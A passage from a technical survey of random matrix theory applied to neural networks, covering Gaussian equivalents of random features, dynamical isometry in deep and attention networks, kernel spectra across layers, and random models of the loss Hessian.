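Dabo and Male explain the independence by expanding powers of the weighted sum. The nth power of Σ W(i,d)X(d,j) is a sum over n choices of the input index d. In the terms that matter, most indices coincide in pairs, and each pair contributes a squared weight times a squared input, which averages out to a constant. If one index remains unpaired, the result is an entry of WX, the linear part. If several different indices remain, the result is a sum of products that fluctuates around zero. Each number m of unpaired indices produces its own Gaussian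 matrix Z_m, independent of the others. So applying He₃ and He₅ to the same matrix WX gives outputs that behave like independent noise, although WX determines both.

The formula describes only the bulk of the spectrum. Placing the outliers correctly requires adding an explicit rank-two matrix, and the theorem for this case assumes that the weights and data have zero third moments. Comparing versions of the formula also requires matching variances. Dabo and Male's statement of Péché's result divides the noise by √n₀ where the variances require √m, and Wen and colleagues print the noise coefficient squared.

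### From spectra to training and test error

The linear map plus noise approximates f(WX) poorly entry by entry. If we plot the entries of each matrix against those of WX, the entries of f(WX) lie exactly on the curve of f, while those of its replacement scatter around a straight line. Liao and Mahoney therefore define equivalence relative to a scalar function of the matrix, such as a trace of the resolvent or a test error. Two random matrices are high-dimensional equivalents for that function if the difference between its values at the two matrices goes to zero as the dimensions grow in proportion.

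An equivalent in this sense is not unique, and the right linear function depends on the scaling. If the input to tanh shrinks to zero as the dimension grows, the Taylor slope of 1 is correct. If the input keeps a variance of 1, as the entries of WX do, the correct slope is 0.606, because tanh flattens large values. Using a slope of 1 in this case would overstate ζ by a factor of 2.7.

Errors are harder to analyze than spectra because the trained last layer depends on the features. Many exact methods for high-dimensional learning also require Gaussian data, and f(Wx) is not a Gaussian vector even when x is, as *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) explains. Gaussian equivalence makes these methods usable by replacing the features and the target with jointly Gaussian variables that have the same means and covariances. Hu and Lu (2020) proved in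 *Universality Laws for High-Dimensional Learning with Random Features* that this replacement leaves the training and test errors of a random feature model unchanged in the proportional limit. Their theorem assumes Gaussian weights and an activation function from a class that excludes ReLU, but they expect the result to hold more widely, and their ReLU simulations support this.

The proof requires the last-layer weights θ to be spread over many neurons. The prediction is θ·f(Wx). If θ used only one neuron, with input weights w, the prediction would be a multiple of f(w·x), which is not Gaussian. If θ is spread over many neurons, the prediction is a sum of many weakly dependent terms, and a central limit theorem makes it nearly Gaussian. One proves this for all sufficiently spread-out θ and then shows that training almost always produces such a θ. The last step replaces the training examples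 with Gaussian ones, one at a time, and bounds the total change in the minimum loss. The test error takes additional work because, as Wen and colleagues note, a small change in the data can move the minimizer a long way while leaving the minimum loss almost unchanged.

### Only the linear part of the target is learnable

The same expansion applies to the target. In the proportional limit, the covariance between the features and any part of the target of degree two or higher vanishes, so those parts become independent noise in the Gaussian equivalent. A random feature model can therefore learn only the linear part of its target, even with a nonlinear activation function.

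Suppose the target is x₁ + (x₂² − 1)/√2, where each term has variance 1. Predicting zero gives a mean squared error of 2. If the numbers of examples and neurons per input stay fixed as the input dimension grows, the test error stays above 1, however large those ratios are. This is plausible because a linear function of 1,000 inputs has 1,000 coefficients, but a general quadratic form has 500,500, and a few thousand examples and neurons are too few to determine them. As before, a layer with ζ = 0 cannot learn the linear part either.

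Targets that depend on a single direction u, such as He₂(u·x), need care. Replacing He₂(u·x) itself with a Gaussian variable generally gives wrong predictions, because it is far from Gaussian. Wen and colleagues recommend treating u·x as the Gaussian variable and then applying the nonlinear function, which is correct in the proportional limit.

### First check: the data

The derivation assumes that the entries of X are independent and roughly Gaussian. The exact distribution matters little if its tails are light. Dabo and Male show that the replacement also works when the variances are unequal, but the slope and noise level then differ for each entry, depending on the variance of that entry's weighted sum.

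Data that fall into classes change more. Liao and Couillet (2018), in *On the Spectrum of Random Features Maps of High Dimensional Data*, studied inputs from several Gaussian classes with different means and covariances. They scaled the differences so that separating the classes was neither trivial nor impossible. The expected inner products between the examples' features then form a matrix with three parts:

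- d₁ times the matrix of inner products between the inputs, which contains the class means;
- d₀ times the identity, which is the noise;
- d₂ times a low-rank matrix that contains the differences between the class covariances.

For inputs of unit variance, d₁ = ζ and d₀ = η − ζ, as in the plain equivalent. The additional coefficient is d₂ = a₂²/2. So the quadratic Hermite term, which acts as noise when the data have no structure, retains information about the classes when their covariances differ.

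Liao and Couillet tested this by clustering 128 examples using only 32 random features. The MNIST digits 6 and 8 differ mostly in their means, while recordings of brain activity (EEG) from healthy volunteers and epileptic patients differ almost entirely in their covariances.

| Activation function | d₁ | d₂ | Accuracy on digits | Accuracy on EEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 0 | 87.3% | 69.6% |
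| ReLU | 0.25 | 0.040 | 82.3% | 91.0% |
| Absolute value | 0 | 0.159 | 57.8% | 99.5% |

The plain linear-plus-noise equivalent would treat the output of the absolute value as pure noise, even though this function separates the EEG recordings almost perfectly. With the low-rank part included, the predicted eigenvalues and leading eigenvectors closely matched those of both real datasets. To make these predictions, Liao and Couillet needed only the class means and covariances, which they estimated from the data.

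For supervised learning, the evidence on mixtures is more divided. Wen and colleagues cite a proof that the equivalent holds for Gaussian mixtures with random labels. They also cite work in which a single Gaussian with matching covariance predicts the wrong error, either because the labels correlate with the class structure or because the classes have different covariances.

### Second check: the tails of the weights

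Gaussian initial weights pass this check automatically. In *Global Law of Conjugate Kernel Random Matrices with Heavy-Tailed Weights*, Guionnet and Piccolo (2025) examined what happens when the weights are independent but occasionally very large, or when almost all of them are zero.

If each neuron has only a few nonzero weights, two neurons that share an input both depend strongly on it, however large the network is. Their overlap ρ then no longer shrinks like 1/√n₀, so its higher powers do not vanish and we cannot treat the remainder as independent noise. Heavy-tailed weights have a similar effect, because one input can dominate a neuron's weighted sum.

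For smooth, bounded, odd activation functions, Guionnet and Piccolo proved that the moments of the spectrum still converge, but η and ζ no longer determine the limits, which depend on the whole distribution of the weights. In simulations with f = arctan, 10,000 inputs, 10,000 examples and 6,500 neurons, heavier tails spread the eigenvalues more widely. They conjecture that the limiting spectrum has no upper edge. If they are right, the usual criterion for spotting outliers would not apply, because there would be no edge to compare eigenvalues with. They were motivated partly by reports of heavy tails in trained weights, but trained weights also depend on one another, and this model assumes independent weights.

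### Third check: the proportions

Nonlinear targets cannot be learned in the proportional limit. Wen and colleagues instead let both the number of examples m and the number of neurons n₁ grow like n₀², which is enough to learn quadratic functions. The inputs are still independent Gaussians, and the weight vectors are random and independent of the data.

At this scale, the variation in the squared overlaps no longer averages out, and (WWᵀ)^∘2 has a nontrivial spectrum. The natural Gaussian equivalent keeps the quadratic term but replaces the n₀(n₀ + 1)/2 quadratic Hermite polynomials of the inputs with independent Gaussian variables. This preserves every mean and covariance but discards the fact that x₁ determines x₁².

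Whether the loss matters depends on the target. Regression on all quadratic polynomials is the simplest case. If the target is a quadratic form that involves many directions about equally, the fitted prediction is a sum of many small contributions and is close to Gaussian. If the target is He₂(u·x), the fit concentrates on the direction u, and its prediction behaves like

α(G² − 1)/√2 + Gaussian noise,

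where G = u·x and α measures how much of the target the model has learned. The first term is a shifted chi-squared variable, and it survives in the limit. It never falls below −0.71α, whereas a Gaussian variable with the same variance does so 24% of the time. A squared loss cannot detect the difference, because it involves only means and covariances. Other losses can.

Wen and colleagues compared two targets for which the Gaussian equivalent makes identical predictions. One was 1 + 2He₂(u·x) + He₃(u·x), which depends on a single direction. The other had quadratic and cubic parts of the same sizes, but with random coefficients spread over all the inputs. They trained with either squared loss or hinge loss, a standard loss for classification, and measured either the squared error or the fraction of misclassified examples. The predictions were correct in all four combinations for the random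 polynomial, but for the single-direction target they were correct only when training used squared loss and the test measured squared error.

The settings of this and their other simulations were as follows.

| Simulation | Inputs | Examples | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test error for the two targets | 50 | 1,250 | ReLU, penalty 10⁻³ |
| Distribution of the predictions | 50 | 2,500 | f(x) = x², 1,250 neurons, squared loss, penalty 10⁻³ |
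| Shape of the decision boundary | 30 | 2,250 | Penalty 10⁻³ |
| Whether a perfect fit to the labels exists | 50 | 1,125 | 60 trials per setting |
| Loss as the number of neurons varies | 40 | 1,200 | Logistic loss, penalty 10⁻⁴ |
| Loss as the number of examples varies | 40 | Varied | 1,600 neurons, logistic loss, penalty 10⁻⁴ |

Their repair is to treat the important direction separately. With t = u·x, the conditional Gaussian equivalent represents the centered features as

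a₁r₁t + a₂r₂He₂(t) + an independent Gaussian vector,

where r₁ lists each neuron's overlap with u and r₂ lists the squares of those overlaps. The variable t and its square stay exact, and everything else becomes Gaussian. A target that depends on s directions requires s(s + 1)/2 quadratic terms of this kind. Since s stays fixed while the network grows, the model remains solvable, and its errors follow from a small set of equations.

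In the simulations, the conditional version corrected the test errors and reproduced the skewed distribution of predictions. It also described a classifier whose true boundary is two parallel planes, which no linear classifier can represent. For noisy labels that depend on one direction, it correctly predicted the number of neurons at which a perfect fit becomes possible, while the plain equivalent predicted the wrong number. It tracked the training and test losses of nearly unregularized logistic regression, including the double descent peak.

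The theorem behind the repair covers fewer cases than the simulations. It assumes a polynomial activation function with a small but nonzero linear coefficient, which excludes ReLU and x². It also assumes a smooth loss, which excludes the hinge loss. The evidence for those cases is good but only numerical. If the target does not depend on individual directions of this kind, the theorem reduces to the plain equivalent.

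For a real dataset, it isn't obvious which limit to use. MNIST has 60,000 training images with 784 pixels each, so the ratio of examples to input dimension is about 77, and the ratio of examples to squared input dimension is about 0.1. In the simulation that exposed the failure, these ratios were 25 and 0.5. The ratios don't determine which limit applies, so it is more useful to plot the distribution of the fitted model's predictions on new data. Wen and colleagues point out that this distribution must be roughly Gaussian for the plain equivalent to hold.

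### Fourth check: independence between weights and data

All these results are derived for W independent of the data. Some forms of dependence are harmless, such as the dependence in recurrent networks, where activity feeds back through the same weights at every moment and the input to the weights therefore depends on the weights themselves.

Clark (2026), in *Linear equivalence of nonlinear recurrent neural networks*, considered N units with a matrix J of independent random connections, each with variance g²/N. In the standard model, unit i has an internal state xᵢ and an output f(xᵢ), and it follows

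dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼf(xⱼ).

For g > 1, this network can generate chaotic activity without any external input. Clark showed that the covariances between its outputs over time match those of a linear network with the same J, in which independent noise drives each unit. At frequency ω, the covariance matrix is approximately

c(ω) M(ω)M(ω)†, with M(ω) = (I − βJ/(1 + iω))⁻¹,

where † denotes the conjugate transpose. The number β is the average slope of f over a unit's activity, and it plays the part of √ζ. The function c(ω) is the power spectrum of the activity that the linear response misses, the counterpart of η − ζ. Both come from dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT), which replaces the large network with one typical unit driven by noise whose statistics are found self-consistently.

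The formula predicts the covariance between any two different units for the network's actual connections, which is more detailed than matching spectra. These covariances are typically of order 1/√N, and the prediction error is of order 1/N. Shen and Hu had proposed the formula and supported it with simulations. Clark and Wakhloo derived it at about the same time by different methods, Wakhloo for the standard model. Clark removes two units from the network and works out how the rest would behave without them. The feedback between the two units and the rest is manageable because each unit only weakly influences any other.

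Training can create a much stronger dependence. Suppose gradient descent gives every weight vector a component of size c along the same direction. Every pair of neurons then has an overlap of about c², which does not shrink as the network grows, and the higher Hermite terms no longer reduce to independent noise. We therefore cannot expect the formula with √ζ and √(η − ζ) to hold for trained weights.

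Even so, Gaussian models often work for trained networks. Wen and colleagues cite several numerical studies in which such models closely predicted errors on real data and with features from trained networks. This is less surprising given the general form of the equivalence, which takes the mean and covariance of the features as given. For a trained network, one has to estimate the mean and covariance because they can no longer be computed from η and ζ. The method is therefore useful for predicting how a new last layer will perform on existing features, but it does not explain how training produced them. Agreement under squared loss is also weak evidence that the features are effectively Gaussian, because in simulations by Wen and colleagues the Gaussian equivalent gave the correct squared error even when the predictions were visibly skewed.

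## Carrying the calculation through many layers

In a deep network, a signal passes through many random matrices and activation functions in turn, and their distortions multiply. The input-output Jacobian J measures the total. Each layer multiplies a small change in its input by the weight matrix W and then, neuron by neuron, by the slope of f. With L layers,

J = D_L W_L ··· D₂W₂ D₁W₁,

where the diagonal matrix D_l contains the slopes in layer l. Gradient descent sends the output error back to the early layers through essentially the same product, transposed. An error in a direction with a tiny singular value hardly reaches them, and one in a direction with a huge singular value arrives so magnified that the learning rate has to be small.

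Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, calculated the whole distribution of these singular values for wide random networks with N neurons in every layer. In such a network the weighted sums are close to Gaussian, and within a few layers their variance usually settles near a fixed value q*. If the weights have variance σ_w²/N, the mean squared singular value of one layer is

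χ = σ_w² E[f′(√q* z)²],

and that of J is χ^L. With 100 layers, χ = 1.1 gives about 14,000 and χ = 0.9 gives about 0.00003, so gradients explode or vanish unless χ is very close to 1. For ReLU, whose slope is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, χ = 1 means σ_w² = 2.

Setting χ = 1 controls only the average. Dynamical isometry is the stronger condition that all the singular values of J are close to 1, so that J roughly preserves the length of every small change.

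### Multiplying spectra with free probability

The spectrum of a product normally depends on how the eigenvectors of the factors line up. Free probability deals with large matrices whose eigenvectors have no preferred alignment, which it calls free. For free matrices, the spectra of the factors determine the spectrum of the product. The calculation starts from the Stieltjes transform G of each factor, forms M(z) = zG(z) − 1, inverts that function, and defines the S-transform

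S(z) = (1 + z) / (z M⁻¹(z)).

The S-transform of a product of freely independent matrices is the product of their S-transforms, so the S-transform of JJᵀ is the product of those for D² and WWᵀ, raised to the power L. Inverting the S-transform then gives the eigenvalue density of JJᵀ.

The slopes in D depend on the weights, so it isn't obvious that the rule applies. Pennington and colleagues relied on simulations of networks of width 1,000, which closely matched the predicted densities. Collins and Hayase later proved the required freeness for networks with orthogonal weights (as noted in Hayase, Collins and Karakida, 2025, *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention*).

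The variance of the spectrum is much easier to calculate. Let A and B be free matrices whose eigenvalues average 1, and let a₂ and b₂ be their average squared eigenvalues. The average squared eigenvalue of AB is then a₂ + b₂ − 1, so the variances add. The squared singular values of an orthogonal matrix all equal 1, so it adds no variance. Those of a square Gaussian matrix follow the Marchenko–Pastur law with c = 1 and add a variance of 1. The squared slopes of ReLU, rescaled to average 1, are 0 or 2 with equal probability, and they also add 1.

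| Network | Variance per layer | Variance after L layers | Largest squared singular value for L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, orthogonal weights | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Linear, Gaussian weights | 1 | L | 273 |
| ReLU, orthogonal weights | 1 | L | 270 |
| ReLU, Gaussian weights | 2 | 2L | 544 |

The last column grows in proportion to L. In Pennington and colleagues' formulas, the square of the largest singular value grows linearly, although they sometimes describe the singular value itself as growing linearly.

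### Why ReLU cannot reach isometry and tanh can

For a given input, about half the neurons in a ReLU layer are off. A single such layer therefore blocks about half of all directions, whatever the weights. At least half the singular values of J are zero, and the others must be larger to keep the average at 1.

Hard tanh, a piecewise linear version of tanh, has slope 1 between −1 and 1 and slope 0 elsewhere. With orthogonal weights, the variance is L(1/p − 1), where p is the fraction of neurons with slope 1. Making the weighted sums smaller pushes p towards 1, so the variance can be as small as we like at any fixed depth L. With Gaussian weights, the variance can't fall below L, because the weights alone contribute 1 per layer.

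To keep the variance at 1/4 after 200 layers, only about one neuron in 800 may have slope 0, which requires weighted sums with a standard deviation of about 0.31. Each layer blocks 1/800 of the directions, so 200 layers can interfere with at most a quarter of them. The remaining three quarters pass through every layer and are only rescaled by the overall weight scale, 1/√p per layer, or about 1.13 over all 200. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2018), in *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks*, derived the full limiting spectrum for this case, which has a spike at 1.13 and all other singular values below 0.82.

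So the network reaches isometry by starting out almost linear. This also works for a ReLU whose kink is moved from 0 to −1/2, f(x) = max(0, x + 1/2) − 1/2, because small inputs then fall on the sloped part. Centering ReLU by subtracting a constant, as the earlier sections did, does not move the kink or change the slopes. Smooth variants of ReLU also work. In every case the weights must be orthogonal, because any spread in their singular values grows without limit as layers are added.

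### The training-speed experiments

To test whether isometry matters, Pennington and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 200 layers of 400 neurons on CIFAR-10. All had χ = 1 at the start. They compared nearly linear tanh networks (σ_w² = 1.05), tanh networks with σ_w² = 2, and ReLU networks with σ_w² = 2, each in an orthogonal and a Gaussian version. They trained every version with four optimizers for 100,000 steps in batches of 1,000 images, searched for the best learning rate each time, and averaged the results over 30 random starts.

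As the theory predicts, orthogonal weights clearly beat Gaussian ones for the nearly linear tanh network and made little difference for the other two. The fastest network, orthogonal tanh with σ_w² = 1.05, learned several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU networks. The comparison between orthogonal and Gaussian weights is better evidence that the spectrum matters, because replacing ReLU with tanh changes much else. The ranking was the same for all four optimizers.

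They also measured how training time depends on depth L for orthogonal tanh networks. The best learning rate fell like 1/L, and the number of steps grew only like √L. But they counted steps only until the network reached about 25% accuracy, on a task where guessing gives 10%, so the √L law describes the beginning of training.

Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, extended the theory to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position of an image. They first tested which depths and initial weight variances allow training. As two inputs pass through a random network, the correlation between them approaches a fixed value, and the difference from that value decays like exp(−l/ξ) with depth l. The theory gives ξ from the initial weight variance. In networks of 10 to 600 layers trained on MNIST, training worked up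 to a depth of about 6ξ.

They then compared two 4,000-layer networks with the same weight variance. With Gaussian weights, accuracy on MNIST was still below 60% after 90,000 steps, or about 60 passes through the data. With orthogonal weights, test accuracy passed 60% after one pass and reached 95% after about seven. They also trained networks of up to 10,000 layers using a refined orthogonal scheme and none of the usual architectural aids. The number of passes needed did not depend on depth.

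These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because practitioners use residual connections and normalization layers to make deep networks trainable. A residual connection adds a block's input, sometimes multiplied by a strength α, to the block's output. The block's Jacobian becomes αI plus a correction. If the correction is small, all the singular values stay near α, even if the block contains ReLU. Normalization layers keep activations from growing or shrinking with depth. Networks with both can train at hundreds of layers with ordinary Gaussian weights, and ReLU doesn't have the large disadvantage in them that it had in the 2017 experiments.

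### The Gram matrix and the NTK, layer by layer

The Jacobian describes the network around one input, but to find the learning speeds on a whole training set we need the kernels. Fan and Wang (2020), in *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel*, found the kernels' spectra when every width n_l grows in proportion to the number of examples m and the number of layers stays fixed. They work with K_l = (1/n_l) Y_lᵀY_l, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as layer l's Gram matrix up to a factor m/n_l. K₀ is the corresponding matrix for the inputs, and f has η = 1.

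Two things happen to the spectrum in each layer. The activation function moves every eigenvalue λ to 1 − ζ + ζλ, which is the linear-plus-noise equivalent at work. The finite number of neurons then adds sampling noise, just as a finite number of examples did for the sample covariance matrix. With γ_l = m/n_l, the new Stieltjes transform solves

G_l(z) = average over λ of 1 / [z − (1 − ζ + ζλ)(1 − γ_l + γ_l z G_l(z))],

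where λ runs over the spectrum of the previous layer. Starting from the spectrum of the data, one solves this equation once per layer. If all the λ equal 1, or if ζ = 0, it reduces to the Marchenko–Pastur quadratic.

The equation implies a simple rule for the variance v_l of the eigenvalues, whose mean stays at 1:

v_l = ζ²v_{l−1} + γ_l.

A nonlinear function shrinks the existing spread, while a finite width adds to it. In an infinitely wide network γ_l = 0, and each further layer brings the kernel closer to the identity. In a linear network ζ = 1, so each layer adds γ_l to the spread, which grows without limit. Fan and Wang simulated a network with five layers of 6,000 neurons and a rescaled arctan, for which ζ ≈ 0.956, on 3,000 Gaussian examples with 1,000 inputs each. The rule gives a variance of 3 for the inputs and about 4.0 after the fifth layer. The simulated spectra widened with depth,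 and their densities agreed closely with the theory.

The NTK has the same limiting spectrum as a weighted sum of these kernels:

rI + K_L + ζK_{L−1} + ζ²K_{L−2} + … + ζ^L K₀,

with r = (a − ζ) + (a² − ζ²) + … + (a^L − ζ^L) and a = E[f′(z)²]. For any nonlinear f, a is greater than ζ, so r is positive and the bulk stays away from zero. In the arctan network, r is about 2.6 and the average eigenvalue about 8. Apart from a vanishing fraction of directions, then, none starts learning at less than about a third of the average speed. K_L alone, which governs training of the last layer only, has no such floor.

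The proof requires f to be twice differentiable, which excludes ReLU, and the training examples to be nearly orthogonal. Fan and Wang tested the second condition on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a network with five layers of 10,000 neurons. After they removed the images' ten leading principal components, both predictions fitted well. On the original images, the prediction for K_L still fitted, but the one for the NTK did not. Real images share strong patterns, and the NTK formula is more sensitive to them than the K_L formula.

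### When depth is comparable to width

All these results take the width to infinity while the depth stays fixed, and they can fail if the depth grows with the width. A Gaussian layer of width N multiplies the squared length of a given vector by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 2/N. After L linear layers, the mean square of the total factor is (1 + 2/N)^L, or roughly exp(2L/N). When L is much smaller than N, this is close to 1, so the total factor is close to its mean in nearly every random draw. When L is comparable to N, the factor varies substantially between draws, even when both are large.

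For Gaussian ReLU layers, the variance per layer is 5/N. With 200 layers of 400 neurons, as in the CIFAR-10 experiments, the mean square is about 12, compared with 1 in the infinite-width theory. Those Gaussian networks therefore differed from the orthogonal ones in more than their limiting spectra. Orthogonal weights preserve lengths exactly and avoid most of this problem, which helps to explain how Xiao and colleagues could use the theory to reach 10,000 layers with only 128 channels each.

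The theory for depth and width growing together covers fewer quantities. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) reports that Noci and colleagues described the resulting distribution of the covariance between token embeddings in a modified transformer.

Recurrent networks are the opposite extreme, in which the number of steps goes to infinity before the width. The singular values of the accumulated Jacobian then grow or shrink exponentially in time, at rates called the Lyapunov exponents. The S-transform rule does not apply, because every step reuses the same weights and the factors are not free. *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (Clark, 2026) derives the full set of exponents for the standard chaotic network, which had been an open problem for nearly four decades. Subtracting a threshold s from every exponent makes the directions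 with exponents below s decay, and Clark counts these directions by calculating how the linearized network responds to a small input. DMFT reduces the count to a problem about one neuron. The derivation assumes that two limits can be exchanged. It shows that the number of expanding directions is proportional to N, so the largest exponent alone leaves out most of the instability.

### Attention layers

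A transformer works on a sequence of ℓ tokens, each represented by a vector of d numbers. Its attention layers replace each token's vector with a weighted average over all tokens. To find the weights, the layer computes a score S(i,j) for every pair of tokens from two random matrices, called the query and key weights, and applies the softmax function:

A(i,j) = exp(βS(i,j)) / Σₖ exp(βS(i,k)).

Each softmax output depends on its whole row through the denominator, so softmax does not act entry by entry. Hayase and colleagues proved that a linear-plus-noise equivalent still exists when ℓ grows in proportion to d, β stays fixed and the token vectors are orthonormal. With many tokens, the denominator is almost the same for every row, so the layer behaves like an entrywise exponential. After centering and rescaling, this exponential has η = exp(β²) − 1 and ζ = β².

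Each row of A sums to 1, so A has one singular value near 1, which corresponds to averaging over all the tokens. Almost all the others are of order 1/√d, typically about 0.04 for d = ℓ = 1,000 and β = 1. The scores are products of shared random matrices, and the squares of these small singular values follow Pennington and Worah's law in the limit. Earlier work had modelled the scores as independent and predicted the Marchenko–Pastur law. For β = 1 and square matrices, the variance of the squared singular values is about 1.34 times their squared mean, compared with 1 under Marchenko–Pastur. Hayase and colleagues' simulations at d = 1,000 agreed with the new law after they excluded the three largest singular values. The theorem does not describe outliers other than the one near 1.

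The gap between 1 and 0.04 matters in deep networks because a layer that mostly averages makes the tokens more alike, and a stack of such layers soon makes them indistinguishable, which is called rank collapse. Larger scores prevent the averaging but cause entropy collapse, in which each token attends to a few random others and training becomes unstable. Giorlandino and Goldt found that, for long sequences of initially uncorrelated tokens, the transition to entropy collapse occurs when the standard deviation of the scores reaches √(2 log ℓ), or about 3.7 for ℓ = 1,024 tokens. Beyond that point, the few largest exponentials dominate the softmax denominator.

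No score scale avoids both problems in a deep stack of attention layers alone, but residual connections preserve the differences between tokens. The minimum residual strength needed for training depends on the depth of the network. Giorlandino and Goldt calculated which combinations of residual strength and score scale should be trainable in a 60-layer version of the language model BERT, then trained two networks from each predicted regime on a dataset of short stories. The networks with small initial scores and strong residual connections trained successfully, and those in the two collapse regimes failed to train. Six runs are a small sample, but the theory also closely predicted the average similarity between tokens from layer to layer.

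Language models that generate text use causal attention, in which a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Li and Yao (2026), in *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry*, point out that this slows the collapse. If all scores are zero, ordinary attention has a single nonzero singular value. Causal attention averages over each token and those before it, and its squared singular values add up to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/ℓ for ℓ tokens, or about 6.8 for 512 tokens. Li and Yao extend the comparison to nonzero scores by replacing the score matrix with a diagonal matrix of its singular values. This is a strong simplification, because softmax depends on the individual entries, and two matrices with the same singular values can produce different attention patterns.

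Multiplying the spectra of several attention layers would also require the layers to be independent. *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026) reports that attention matrices in a transformer are correlated. In trained transformers, products of attention matrices sampled from successive depths approached rank one. Normalizing the columns as well as the rows slowed the approach to rank one in the early layers, but it brought no general improvement for independent random matrices, so a calculation that assumed independent layers would have missed the benefit.

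### Initial spectra and final accuracy

The evidence so far concerns whether networks start to train and how quickly. The convolutional experiments show unusually clearly that final accuracy is a separate question. Xiao and colleagues trained networks of 32 to 8,192 layers on CIFAR-10 with orthogonal filters that spread their weight evenly over neighbouring pixels. Training accuracy reached 100%, except in the deepest network, which they stopped early. Test accuracy fell steadily with depth, and the deepest network did barely better than a fully connected one.

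Test accuracy probably fell with depth because repeated averaging over neighbouring pixels wipes out spatial detail. When Xiao and colleagues put all the initial weight on the central pixel, accuracy no longer fell with depth. A 10,000-layer network reached 82%, compared with about 70% for a 2,048-layer network with evenly spread filters. Both kinds of filter are orthogonal and allow dynamical isometry, so the singular values of the Jacobian cannot explain the difference.

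The extra layers did not improve accuracy either. A 50-layer network that kept the images at full resolution reached 89.9%. Xiao and colleagues concluded that test performance levels off after tens or hundreds of layers, and that residual connections and batch normalization probably improve what a network learns as well as making it trainable.

The most isometric initialization did not learn fastest. Pennington and colleagues tracked the singular values of orthogonal tanh networks during training. Networks with a small positive q* stayed nearly isometric for longer than those with q* = 0, whose singular values all begin at exactly 1. Learning speed and test accuracy both peaked at this positive value, so the experiment does not show whether isometry improves generalization or only speeds up learning.

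The calculation of J doesn't use the labels, so it gives the same answer for a learnable task as for random labels. This also limits what we can learn about training from an initial spectrum.

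## Estimating the curvature of the loss

The Hessian of the loss, unlike the input-output Jacobian, depends on the labels, and its largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate. Near a minimum, the loss along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is roughly a parabola with curvature λ, and a gradient step with learning rate s multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − sλ. If λ is greater than 2/s, this factor is below −1, so every step overshoots and lands farther away on the other side. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a quadratic loss with curvatures 20 and 1, for which the limit is s = 0.1. At s = 0.09, each step multiplies the displacement in the steep direction by −0.8, so it shrinks toward zero. At s = 0.11, the factor is −1.2, and gradient descent diverges even though the other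 direction converges.

If λ is negative, the factor exceeds 1 for every learning rate. A critical point, where the gradient is zero, is then not a minimum, and gradient descent can escape it and lower the loss by moving along the eigenvector of λ. Each negative eigenvalue gives one such direction.

### A random model of critical points

With a squared loss and a single output f, the Hessian is a sum of two matrices, H = H₀ + H₁, where

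H₀ = (1/m) JᵀJ and H₁ = (1/m) Σ e_μ ∇²f(x_μ).

Here J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters (in the previous section, they were with respect to the inputs), and e_μ is the residual (prediction minus target) on example μ. The nonzero eigenvalues of H₀ are those of the NTK divided by m. H₀ has no negative eigenvalues, so all negative curvature comes from H₁, which vanishes when the network fits every example.

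Pennington and Bahri (2017), in *Geometry of Neural Network Loss Surfaces via Random Matrix Theory*, replaced both parts with random matrices. They modelled H₀ as a Wishart matrix, the kind whose spectrum follows the Marchenko–Pastur law, and H₁ as a Wigner matrix, which is symmetric with otherwise independent entries and has a semicircular eigenvalue density. In this model φ is the number of parameters per data point, and the energy ε is half the mean squared residual. If H₀ has a mean eigenvalue of 1, the semicircle has radius 2√(2ε). Free probability gives the spectrum of the sum through the equation

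z = 1/G + 1/(1 − φG) + 2εG.

When φ is tiny, H₀ is close to the identity, so the eigenvalues of H form a semicircle centred on 1. The smallest eigenvalues reach zero when 2√(2ε) = 1, or ε = 1/8. The model predicts that every critical point below this threshold energy is a minimum. The threshold falls to about 0.044 for φ = 1/4 and to zero for φ = 1.

Above the threshold, the fraction of negative eigenvalues grows as the 3/2 power of the excess energy. The eigenvalue density rises as the square root of the distance from its lower edge. If the edge lies a small distance d below zero, the area under the density between the edge and zero is proportional to d^(3/2), and d is proportional to the excess energy. Doubling the excess therefore multiplies the number of negative eigenvalues, and so of escape directions, by about 2.8.

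Pennington and Bahri tested this on small tanh networks with one hidden layer, trained to memorize random data. The 3/2 power fitted well for critical points with few negative eigenvalues. The fitted threshold, which is the energy of the minima, was close to ½(1 − φ)². They reported this formula as an observation and did not explain it. The random model does not explain it either, since its threshold at φ = 1/2 is 0.011, while the formula gives 0.125. Near φ = 1, the model's threshold shrinks as (1 − φ)³ and the observed one as (1 − φ)², so rescaling the energy by a constant would not reconcile them.

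The agreement on the exponent is weaker evidence than it looks, because any density with a square-root edge would give 3/2. The assumptions behind the model are all questionable:

- **The entries of J are independent Gaussians.** In a real network, the derivatives for different parameters share the same inputs and neurons. The NTK formula in the previous section gives a different spectrum from Marchenko–Pastur.
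- **The residuals are independent of J.** At a critical point the gradient Jᵀe is zero, which already ties them together.
- **H₁ is a Wigner matrix.** Agarwala, Pedregosa and Pennington (2022), in *Second-order regression models exhibit progressive sharpening to the edge of stability*, note that in a linear network with one hidden layer, the second derivative with respect to two weights in the same layer is zero. H₁ then has large blocks of zeros. The same is true of a ReLU network away from its kinks. Pennington and Bahri also worked out a version with these blocks, and the exponent survived.
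- **The eigenvectors of H₀ and H₁ are unrelated.** In a network trained on CIFAR-10, Agarwala and colleagues found that the second derivatives were much larger along the top NTK eigenvector than along a random direction.

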